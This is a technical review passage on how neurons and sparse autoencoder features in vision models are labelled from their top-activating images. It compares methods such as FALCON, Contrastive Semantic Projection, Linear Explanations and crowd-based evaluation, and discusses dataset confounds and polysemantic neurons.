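The balanced test set also makes labels look more precise than they would be in practice. If GPT-4.1 finds the labelled concept in 70% of activating images and 30% of the others, the F1 on a balanced set is 70%. But a typical face feature is active for only about 4% of the collection. If we applied the label to the whole collection, only about 9% of the images that fit it would activate the feature. SLQ is therefore more useful for comparing ways of choosing images than for judging whether a label is reliable.

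### Ranking and cropping

Researchers usually rank images by the average of the feature map, but ranking them by its maximum can give a different order. The maximum favours images in which something small activates the neuron strongly.

The choice of images also affects comparisons between methods. In their crowd study, Bai and colleagues showed people the images with the highest average activation. They acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better, and they say that no choice of images would be good for all the methods.

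Cropping the activating images can improve or worsen a neuron's description. Bai and colleagues give examples in which crops removed misleading surroundings and led to better labels. For one neuron, however, the crops showed such small regions that the captioner tended to describe irrelevant things. Two uncropped images made it clearer that the neuron responded to dogs or similar animals.

Dreyer and colleagues crop more selectively. They trace a neuron's activation back to the parts of the image that contributed to it, and crop out any part that contributed less than 1% as much as the most important part. This removes irrelevant background but, like the simpler crops, would probably leave the cat in the carton.

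Meissen and colleagues could not test this kind of cropping, because their features come from a single vector that summarises the whole image and has no feature map. Bai and colleagues support cropping only with selected examples, so it's hard to say how much it helps on average.

### Which collection the images come from

SLQ uses new images, but Meissen and colleagues took them from the same collection as the images used to write the label. If cats and cartons appear together throughout the collection, the new images will have the same confounder. Finding out whether a label depends on the collection requires images from a different one.

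In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, a language model, in each of four text collections. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets or bags. Anyone who used only one of these collections could have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

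Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained a neuron's most activating sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. The patterns depended heavily on which collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. However, the sample was small. Bolukbasi and colleagues say they annotated 25 neurons, but their table lists only 25 sets of sentences across all four collections, so the average may come from just a few neurons.

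Two annotators both found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that ranked highest along random directions in BERT's vector space. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the vector space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, and that topic differs between collections. Annotator error may also account for some of the patterns.

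Combining the collections would help only partly. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from each of two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten activations from one collection were higher than all ten from the other, so the ten strongest sentences in the combined set would all come from one collection. Describing the top examples from each collection separately and comparing the descriptions would be safer.

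The choice of image collection can change the label a neuron gets. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection to label ten neurons of a vision model, once with the ADE20k image collection and once with Pascal. Half of the neurons got the same or similar labels from both collections, and the other half got very different ones. According to the paper, the cause may be that things appear more often in one collection than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal but only 0.5% of ADE20k.

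A difference that large could easily change a label. For example, a neuron might respond equally to dogs and to shaggy rugs. If rugs appear in 1% of the images in both collections, never together with a dog, then a random set of 15 activating images from Pascal would have about 14 with dogs and one with a rug. A set from ADE20k would have about five with dogs and ten with rugs. A describing model would probably write "dogs" for the first set and "rugs" for the second, and each label would omit something the neuron responds to.

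Ten neurons are too few to show how common such disagreements are. Network Dissection also takes its labels from the annotated images, so changing the collection can change the available words. CLIP-Dissect allows a cleaner test because the user can choose the images and the word list independently, as Oikarinen and Weng point out. This let them test it on bird neurons with a collection that had no birds.

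A collection can also differ from the images the network was built for. To label the neurons of a network that classifies satellite images, Bai and colleagues used a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs. In one late layer, 42% of the neurons got labels about fishing. Deleting all of these neurons did not change the accuracy in any of the ten classes, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the neurons were irrelevant to the task.

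The label "fishing" most likely came from the ordinary photographs, and it is not evidence of how the network classifies land. These neurons may also output zero for nearly every image. The top-ranked images would then be arbitrary and could be the same for hundreds of neurons, which might explain why so many got the same label. A pipeline could avoid this by checking that the top images activate the neuron at all before describing them.

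Bai and colleagues also tried Describe-and-Dissect with CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures, and concluded that it still worked well, based on examples of labels that fit the new top images, such as "blue-themed oceanic scenes". A neuron's label can fit the top images from each collection and still change between collections, so we would need to know how often the same neuron gets the same label from both.

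### When someone alters the network

Even with the collection and all other settings fixed, the top images can change if someone alters the network. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues consider an adversary who manipulates a model to mislead people trying to interpret it. They frame the manipulation as an optimisation problem and show several ways to change what popular methods based on highly activating images appear to reveal about convolutional networks. A describing model couldn't detect the manipulation, because it would receive only the altered selection of images. Someone auditing another party's network therefore can't rely on top images alone, however carefully they choose the collection and the number of images.

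## Adding images that do not activate the neuron

Photographs of cats in cartons cannot show whether the carton neuron responds to the cat, but if a photograph of a cat on a sofa barely activates the neuron, we can rule out the label "cat". An unrelated picture, such as one of a mountain, also barely activates the neuron, but it does not help rule out that label.

Weakly activating images can only show that a label is too broad. To show that "cat in a carton" is too narrow, we would need an empty carton that activates the neuron strongly, and the comparison set excludes such images. A lack of empty cartons in the set is some indirect evidence. If the neuron responded only when a cat was also present, empty cartons would activate it weakly, and a search for similar images with low activation would probably find a few. But the set could also lack them because the collection has none, and a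 describing model cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Deleting the words that both sets share

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built this kind of comparison into FALCON, which works as follows:

1. Take the images that activate the neuron above a threshold, and crop each one to the region responsible for the activation.
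2. For each crop, use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images.
3. Extract the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions and score each word.
4. Find weakly activating images that otherwise resemble the activating ones, and extract words from them in the same way, but without cropping.
5. Delete every word from the first list that also appears in the second.

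FALCON scores a word by finding, for each image, the highest CLIP similarity among the captions that contain the word, or zero if none do, and averaging this over the images. It keeps words that score above 0.08.

FALCON selects weakly activating images that activate the neuron less than average but whose activations on all the other neurons in the same layer are close to those of a typical activating image (a dot product of at least 0.7). The weakly and highly activating images should then differ only in what the neuron responds to.

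One neuron's activating images showed komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A method that returned only the highest-scoring word would have labelled the neuron "white". The weakly activating images also showed white dogs, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words.

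FALCON either deletes a word or keeps it, which Bouanani and colleagues criticise because a word can be partly relevant. The low threshold makes this worse. If matching captions have a similarity of 0.32, a word reaches the threshold of 0.08 by appearing for a quarter of the images. So if a quarter of the carton neuron's comparison images had a box in the background, FALCON could delete "box" even though every activating image shows one.

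FALCON also leaves most neurons without a label. Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten strongly activating images per neuron, and only about 20% of neurons in the models they tested had that many. Some of those neurons still responded to apparently unrelated things, such as mushrooms and water towers. This helps explain why FALCON found a concept for so few output neurons in Hoang and colleagues' comparison. Kalibhat and colleagues found that images activating two neurons at once were easier to describe, so they labeled groups of neurons, which is less useful for learning what a single neuron does. For one group, the search found no weakly activating images.

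### Pairing each top image with a similar one

Bouanani and colleagues keep the idea of comparison but apply it to single neurons. For each of a neuron's top images, they find the image in the collection with the most similar CLIP vector among those that activate the neuron less than average. For example, an image of a cat in a carton might be paired with one of a cat in a basket.

They then give a multimodal model two three-by-three grids, one with the top nine images and one with their counterparts, and ask it for three concepts that are present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second. Apart from the second grid, the prompt is almost the same as the one they use with activating images alone, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what effect the extra images have.

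The test covered 200 sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP model, with three labels for each. Of the 600 labels, 390 were distinct when the labeling model received only activating images, and 529 were distinct when it received both grids. The average label also grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. For one feature, the activating images showed women in various settings and the non-activating counterparts mostly showed men. The labels from both grids consistently mentioned women, while the labels from activating images alone described broader things such as human activity.

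Simulation correlation is better evidence of accuracy than a drop in repeated labels, because it compares each label with the feature's activations on real photographs. It rose significantly for all but one of the InternVL models tested. The largest gain, over 18%, was for InternVL3-38B, which has 38 billion parameters. Bouanani and colleagues suggest that more capable models benefit more from the second grid.

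The comparison images helped less when the team added the generated labels to the class names of ImageNet-21k. Labels written with comparison images raised diffusion mean activation (how strongly pictures generated from a label activate the neuron) by a relative 10.26% over the class names, compared with 8.01% for labels written from activating images alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding generated labels of either kind. The comparison images added less than one percentage point, bringing the average to 42.3%, and nearly all of that gain came from two of the four sources of neurons, ResNet-50 and one of the sparse autoencoders.

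### Subtracting what the pair has in common

Comparison images can also help choose a label from a list. Bouanani and colleagues use them this way in Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), which extends SemanticLens. SemanticLens represents a neuron by the average CLIP vector of its top images. Before averaging, CSP removes from each top image's vector some of what it shares with the vector of its comparison image.

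Let $u$ be the CLIP vector of an activating image and $w$ the vector of its counterpart, both of length 1. CSP replaces $u$ with

$$v = u - \gamma\,\langle u, w\rangle\, w.$$

The inner product $\langle u, w\rangle$ is the cosine similarity of the two images, and $\langle u, w\rangle\, w$ is the part of $u$ in the direction of $w$. The number $\gamma$ sets the fraction of that part to remove, from none at $\gamma = 0$ to all of it at $\gamma = 1$. CSP then adds the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and chooses the label whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the sum.

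A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose that the activating image's vector is a mixture of the neuron's concept $c$ (the carton) and a confounder $f$ (the cat), so that $u = \alpha c + \beta f$, and that the counterpart shows only the cat, so that $w = f$. Substituting these gives

$$v = \alpha c + (1-\gamma)\,\beta f - \gamma\,\alpha\,\langle c, f\rangle\, f.$$

(The paper leaves out the $\alpha$ in the last term, apparently by mistake.) As $\gamma$ rises, the middle term shrinks, which removes the cat. But if the vectors for "carton" and "cat" overlap, the last term also removes part of the carton.

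As a two-dimensional example, let "cat" be $f = (1, 0)$ and "carton" be $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.75$. The activating image is then $u = (0.96, 0.28)$, which is mostly cat. Subtraction changes it to $(0.48, 0.28)$ with $\gamma = 0.5$ and to $(0, 0.28)$ with $\gamma = 1$. The list of labels also contains "brown paper", $(0, 1)$, which overlaps with "carton" but is orthogonal to "cat". The table gives the inner product of each label with the image's vector.

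| Label | No subtraction | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 |
| "carton" | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| "brown paper" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Without subtraction, CSP would choose "cat". Removing half of the shared part makes "carton" the best label, though only narrowly. Removing all of it also takes away whatever "carton" has in common with "cat", and "brown paper" wins. (The overlap between "cat" and "carton" is larger here than the paper assumes, which makes the effect easier to see.)

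When the list contained only class names, CSP's labels for real neurons had a diffusion mean activation of 40.9% averaged over the four sources, compared with 38.5% for CLIP-Dissect and 35.7% for SemanticLens. The five-point gain over SemanticLens is much larger than the gain from adding comparison images to the prompt. Some of it may come from weighting images by activation, which CSP does and SemanticLens does not, rather than from the subtraction.

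For one feature, almost all of the top images showed spiders on webs, and the other methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". Pictures generated from those labels did not activate the feature strongly. The counterparts showed spiders and insects without webs, so CSP subtracted the animal and chose "spider web". Pictures generated from that label activated the feature much more. The feature's fifth-strongest image showed a web with no spider, which also suggests that the spider was incidental.

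CSP's advantage over SemanticLens was smaller on simulation correlation, at 0.242 compared with 0.233. Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to a neuron's whole range of activations, scored higher than both, at 0.276. CSP seems better at finding what activates a neuron most strongly than at predicting how the neuron responds to images in general.

Bouanani and colleagues also tried a simpler score, which subtracts a label's average similarity to the counterparts from its average similarity to the activating images. This is essentially B2T's score applied to neurons, with class names instead of caption keywords as candidates. On ResNet-50, the simpler score reached a diffusion mean activation of 29.6%, compared with 28.2% for SemanticLens and 34.4% for CSP with full subtraction. On one of the sparse autoencoders, the simpler score reached 53.4%, SemanticLens 50.4% and CSP 57.2%. Comparison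 images therefore helped even with plain subtraction, but handling each pair separately helped more.

### When subtraction removes too much

The "brown paper" mistake also happens with real features. One sparse autoencoder feature responded to elephants, and the methods that used only activating images labelled it correctly. The feature's counterparts showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction therefore removed most of the animal content, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

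A neuron that responds only when a cat and a carton appear together would cause a related problem. Its counterparts could show cats without cartons. CSP would then subtract the cat and choose "carton", as it would for a neuron that responds to cartons whether or not a cat is present. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

On ordinary photographs, strong subtraction usually worked best. For ResNet-50 the score rose steadily up to $\gamma = 1$, and for the sparse autoencoder it peaked at 0.9. This was not the case for skin images, where the activating images and their counterparts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. For two vectors of length 1 with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$. This removes most of what the image shows, so accidental differences between the two photographs make up much more of what remains.

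With the eight diagnoses as the only labels, full subtraction had a simulation correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.183 for SemanticLens, which subtracts nothing. After the team added labels that GPT-5.2 wrote from both sets of images, half subtraction had the highest correlation of any method, 0.253, and full subtraction reached 0.216. With only 64 neurons, each average has a standard error above 0.02, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

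GPT-5.2 still wrote useful labels, even though the similarity of the two sets made subtraction harder. Labels written from both sets gave every method a higher correlation than the diagnoses alone. The average gain was 35%, compared with 13% for labels written from activating images only. One neuron's activating images were close-ups taken with a skin-imaging technique, and several methods labelled the neuron with the technique's name. The non-activating images were close-ups of the same kind, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

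### A study in which similar images made labels worse

Meissen and colleagues also tested comparison images in their study of sparse autoencoder features for faces, tissue and satellite images. Randomly chosen images worked well, but similar images worked badly. The table gives the average SLQ-F1, which measures how well GPT-4.1 can use a label to tell new activating images from non-activating ones. GPT-4.1 also wrote the labels, except those in the second column.

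| Comparison images | Faces | Faces (Qwen3-VL) | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by image vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Nearest by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Adding random comparison images gave better results than using none in all three collections. The gain for the tissue images, 0.6 points, is too small to distinguish from noise, but the other two are clear. Qwen3-VL gained 14 points on the faces, which suggests that the smaller model was much less able to identify the relevant feature without comparison images.

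With GPT-4.1, using the most similar comparison images gave labels 2 to 6 points worse than using none. With Qwen3-VL, it gave better labels than using none, but they were about 8 points worse than with random images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the relevant concept are rare.

The two studies found their similar images in different ways, which may explain much of the conflict. Bouanani and colleagues look for the nearest image with below-average activation. Meissen and colleagues shift the activating image's vector along the feature's direction until the feature's value falls within the range of non-activating images, then look for the real image closest to the shifted vector. They aim for the upper end of that range, so the shift is small. For example, if the activating images come from the strongest 10%, the target is the 95th percentile of the non-activating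 values.

The published formula for the second step also searches the whole collection, with no limit on the activation of the image it finds. Unless the code has a filter that the paper does not mention, the search could return an image that activates the feature. Suppose the feature responds to glasses and some of the comparison images show people in glasses. The prompt describes these images as lacking the pattern, so GPT-4.1 has to look for something other than glasses. Mislabeled comparison images could easily be worse than none.

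The collections also differ. Bouanani and colleagues used photographs of many subjects, so a random image would hardly ever contain a cat like the activating images do. Each of Meissen and colleagues' collections contains only faces, only pieces of tissue or only land seen from above. A random face is a fairly close match for another face, particularly because all the faces are in the same position in the frame. The random images in this study therefore already have some of the similarity to the activating images that ordinary photographs would need a nearest-neighbour search to achieve.

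SLQ probably favours random comparison images as well, because it hardly rewards the precision that similar images provide. Suppose a feature responds to round glasses. Comparing it with faces in square glasses should give "round glasses", while comparing it with random faces might give only "glasses". If few of the non-activating test images show glasses, both labels separate activating from non-activating images about equally well. "Glasses" may even score higher, because GPT-4.1 can recognise glasses more reliably than their shape.

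Bouanani and colleagues never tried random comparison images, so their results show that a second grid of similar images is better than no second grid, but not that the images have to be similar. Both studies therefore support adding comparison images, but neither shows whether similar or random ones are better for ordinary photographs. Running the first study's prompt with random images in the second grid would be a simple way to find out.

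### Generating the comparison image

One can also try to generate an image that differs in only one respect, instead of searching for it. Meissen and colleagues shift an image's vector along the feature's direction, once to a high activation and once to a low one, and turn both vectors into pictures with an image generator trained for this purpose. Ideally, the result is a counterfactual pair, such as the same face with and without glasses.

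On the faces, the generated pairs gave GPT-4.1 its best labels, which scored 1.3 points higher than its labels from random comparison images. Qwen3-VL did better with random images. On the tissue and satellite images, the generated pairs did worse than no comparison images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept involved. Glasses and hats are small additions that can be removed from a face, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

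The generated pictures also match the vectors behind them only roughly. When Meissen and colleagues ran generated pictures back through the vision model, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.75 for faces and 0.84 for satellite images. The two pictures in a pair could therefore differ in ways unrelated to the feature. But the satellite pictures matched better than the faces did, so poor reproduction cannot fully explain why the satellite pictures helped less.

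Different features seem to need different comparison images. For the face features, labels made with random images average 65.9% and labels made with generated pairs average 67.2%, but taking the better of the two labels for each feature raises the average to 72.1%. Some of that rise comes simply from picking the higher of two noisy scores. Generating the pairs takes a lot of computation. Training a generator took about three and a half days on four graphics cards, and each new kind of image needs its own generator.

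*From Activation to Intervention* combines generated images with real ones. The method raises or lowers a sparse autoencoder feature in the parts of an image where it is most active, leaves the rest unchanged, and converts the result back into an image. For one bird feature, the highest- and lowest-activating images suggested that it might respond to pale tail feathers, the position of the tail, or the bird being in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that it responds to the tail's colour.

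In the paper's main test, GPT-5.6-Terra uses example images to pick which of two new images activates the neuron more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The test covered two vision models and four image collections: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet. Adding the lowest-activating images to the highest-activating ones raised accuracy for all eight combinations of model and collection, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. For one model on the larger bird collection, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%. The gains were smallest on ImageNet. Low-activation images may help more when every image already shows the same kind of thing, but accuracy on ImageNet was also higher to begin with.

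Adding the edited pictures as well helped in seven of the eight combinations, but by at most 1.8 points. When GPT-5.6-Terra worked from a written description, the edited pictures helped only if the lowest-activating images were missing. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, descriptions written from the highest-activating images alone led to 62.9% correct predictions, and adding the edited pictures raised this to 64.7%. When the lowest-activating images were also included, the figure was 67.3% without the edited pictures and 67.1% with them. The paper suggests that one short sentence cannot hold all the information in the images.

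The edits are also unreliable. When the researchers ran the edited pictures back through the vision model, the feature's activation had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. A picture meant to show more of a feature may show less of it, and the describing model cannot detect this.

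## What the strongest activations leave out

Comparison images help a describing model choose between labels that all fit the top images. But even a label that fits those images perfectly may describe the neuron badly, because the neuron also has smaller activations on thousands of other images, and the network uses those too.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they set only that channel's output to zero, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network, and recorded how its predictions changed.

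The impact of channel $k$ on an image $x$ is

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}.$$

The first term is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, negative if it does so only without it, and zero otherwise. The second is the change in loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Both are fractions of the network's total over all images, and a positive impact means that the channel helps. Top impact is the share of a channel's total impact, ignoring signs, that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images that activate it most:

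$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would have a top impact of 10%. The table gives the averages.

| Top images counted | Share of all images | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
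| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN labels a channel using 15 images, which account for about 0.3% of the channel's impact, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, which account for about 1.5%.

Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly" over the images. This is a fair summary of the first layer but not of the last block, which most labelling studies examine. In the last block, the lower half of the images contributes only 15% of the total impact. Each of the top 15 images has about ten times the impact of an average image, but 15 images are too few to make up much of the total.

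The measure may also understate their role, because it depends on how confident the network is. Suppose removing a channel halves the odds of the correct class. The loss rises by 0.01 if the network had given that class a probability of 99%, but by 0.41, about 40 times as much, if it had given 50%. Top images are often clear examples that the network classifies confidently, so a large change in the network's output can count as a small impact.

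A low top impact doesn't make a label wrong, either. If the carton neuron responds strongly to large cartons and weakly to small ones, a label based on 15 large cartons also covers the small ones. So we need to know what the images with weaker activations show.

### What the images further down the ranking show

In an appendix to CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng took the neurons that were easiest to interpret and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours still fitted these images better than labels for objects did. They judged the fit by looking at examples and did not score it.

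Some of the decline is inevitable, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, because a collection contains a limited number of images of any one object. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, or 0.1% of the total. The top 0.1% of images for a perfect detector of one class would therefore include every image of that class, and at least nine in ten of its top 1% would show something else. If its activations were close to zero for those other images, the label would still be a good description.

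Images outside a neuron's most highly activating set often still produce activations well above zero. For two ResNet-50 neurons that Oikarinen and Weng illustrate, the top 0.01% of images had activations of about 6 to 8, and images between the top 1% and the top 10% had activations of about 1 to 3.

A neuron can also respond weakly to images quite different from those that activate it strongly. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Existing methods labelled only the snow. A larger set of activating images would help only if it reached far enough down the ranking to include the dogs, and the describing model would then have to label a mixture of dogs and skis.

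### Describing the whole range with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The predicted activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image. The method finds the concepts and weights in three steps:

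1. Estimate the probability of every concept in every probing image, using either the collection's own labels or SigLIP. (SigLIP's raw scores are not probabilities, so Oikarinen and Weng first adjust them to match known ImageNet labels.)
2. Fit weights that predict the neuron's activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
3. Build a short explanation from the concepts with the highest weights. Add one concept at a time, and stop at ten or when the next one would raise the correlation on a separate set of images by less than 0.02.

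This method takes its concepts from a fixed vocabulary of 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns, so, like others with a fixed vocabulary, it can't supply the right word if that word is not on the list. But it fits the weights on all the images, including those that barely activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by simulation correlation, which measures how closely activations predicted from an explanation track the neuron's real ones. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average was 0.377 for Linear Explanations with SigLIP, 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.092 for MILAN. The predictions came from a different SigLIP model than the one that helped write the explanations. When an older CLIP model made the predictions instead, Linear Explanations fell to 0.296 and CLIP-Dissect to 0.173, so the use of related models explains only part of Linear Explanations' lead.

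Linear Explanations also used an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, while CLIP-Dissect used a single word. When the same research group later limited Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron, the correlation was 0.241, compared with 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect. So fitting the whole range of activations raised the correlation by about 0.05 at most, and the additional concepts raised it by nearly three times as much.

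A stricter test replaces a neuron's output with the predicted activation and measures how much the network's loss changes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average activation scores 0. Linear Explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022, so neither method comes close to capturing what the neuron contributes to the network. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the remaining error comes from the neurons themselves, which may have no simple explanation.

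### Asking people about more than the top images

These scores all depend on a model to decide whether a concept is present. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used people's judgements instead. Earlier crowd studies had shown people a neuron's top images. This one estimated the correlation between a neuron's activations and people's judgements over all 50,000 validation images. Collecting judgements on every image would cost about $600 for one label of one neuron.

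A random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 fits the label, a random sample of 180 images will contain no example at all about five times out of six. The study therefore draws images unevenly, with probability

$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the same for every image. The other term, $q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)$, is proportional to the distance of the image's activation from the neuron's average, multiplied by the distance of SigLIP's estimate for the label from its average. This favours images that activate the neuron strongly and fit the label. It also favours images that clearly fit the label but barely activate the neuron, which a study of top images would never include. Each judgement then gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Without this correction, the sample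 would make the label look far more common than it is.

People also make mistakes, at a rate of about 23% in this study, so for rare concepts false alarms can easily outnumber real examples. The study therefore combines three people's answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only 15%, while three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior was more accurate in the study's tests.

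Evaluating one label with 180 images and three people per image costs $2.16. The study covered 1,000 labels, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two networks, and cost $2,160. Reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

Two of the five methods, INVERT and MAIA, are new here. INVERT chooses the ImageNet class, or broader group of classes, whose images the neuron best separates from the rest, as measured by AUC. MAIA is a language-model agent that can look at a neuron's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it writes a description. The table gives each method's average correlation over the two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear Explanations was limited to one concept.

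| Method | SigLIP alone | People, with SigLIP as prior | People, with a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations leads in every column, but its lead is smallest in the last one, where the prior is fixed and SigLIP has no part in the judgements. In that column, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is too small to rule out chance on either network. SigLIP also chose the Linear Explanations labels, so using it as the prior may favour them.

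The methods that write their own labels did no better than the simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons for this. These methods describe only strongly activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. But CLIP-Dissect also uses only the top 100 images and came second, so relying on top images cannot fully explain the result.

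This ranking conflicts, for unknown reasons, with the results of Zaigrajew and colleagues, in which Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than CLIP-Dissect on most networks. They also thought its labels were too broad, not too specific. The crowd study used a different version of Describe-and-Dissect, with a small Llama 3.1 model in place of GPT-3.5, according to an earlier report of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). This change probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Bai and colleagues had already got better labels from an older Llama model than from GPT-3.5.

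### Neurons with several meanings

A single label is bound to be incomplete for a polysemantic neuron. One ResNet-50 neuron in Oikarinen and Weng's appendix has the explanation

$$2.45 \times \text{decapod crustacean} + 1.30 \times \text{wind instrument} + 0.47.$$

One neuron has a predicted activation of 2.92 for a picture of a lobster, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for a picture with neither. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "lobster", which leaves out its response to instruments. MILAN labelled it "human hands", perhaps because people in photographs hold both lobsters and flutes. That label merges the two meanings into one that may be unrelated to what activates the neuron.

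A meaning that produces weaker activations can be absent from the top images. Suppose a collection has 250 pictures of crustaceans and 250 of wind instruments, and the activations in each group are normally distributed around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The top 15 images will then include an average of 0.3 pictures of instruments. In most cases, the describing model would receive only pictures of crustaceans.

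*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* clusters the activating images before labelling them. This can separate two meanings only if the set includes images of both. It could work for a neuron that responds about equally to cellphones and rulers, but for neuron 136 it would miss dogs unless the set included the dog images, which activate the neuron more weakly.

A weighted sum can include both meanings and also indicates which produces the higher activation, but it can be harder to interpret. A reader who sees "lobster" and "flute" in the same sum can't tell whether the neuron responds to two unrelated things or to something they share, such as a long jointed shape.

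### Neurons that respond to something missing

Top images are even less informative when a neuron's activation depends on the absence of a concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

A network can use one negative weight to detect that something is missing from an image. In one of the paper's toy examples, a small network sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" has a positive connection to a channel that responds to red and blue pixels, and a negative connection to one that responds to green. The images that activate it most therefore show red and blue pixels, and a model describing them would probably write "red and blue dots". But such dots appear in both classes, and the output's function is to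 detect that green is missing.

Hesse and colleagues look for the image patches that activate the neuron least. They rank the patches before the step that sets negative values to zero, because after that step a patch that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that has no effect.

To test whether such patches suppress neurons, the team took the 100 images that most activate each neuron in a network's final layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activation for three networks.

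| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for random patches. Some drop was to be expected because the team selected these patches for their low activations, but its size suggests that suppression is common in the two convolutional networks. The transformer's result is harder to interpret because even the most activating patches lowered its activation.

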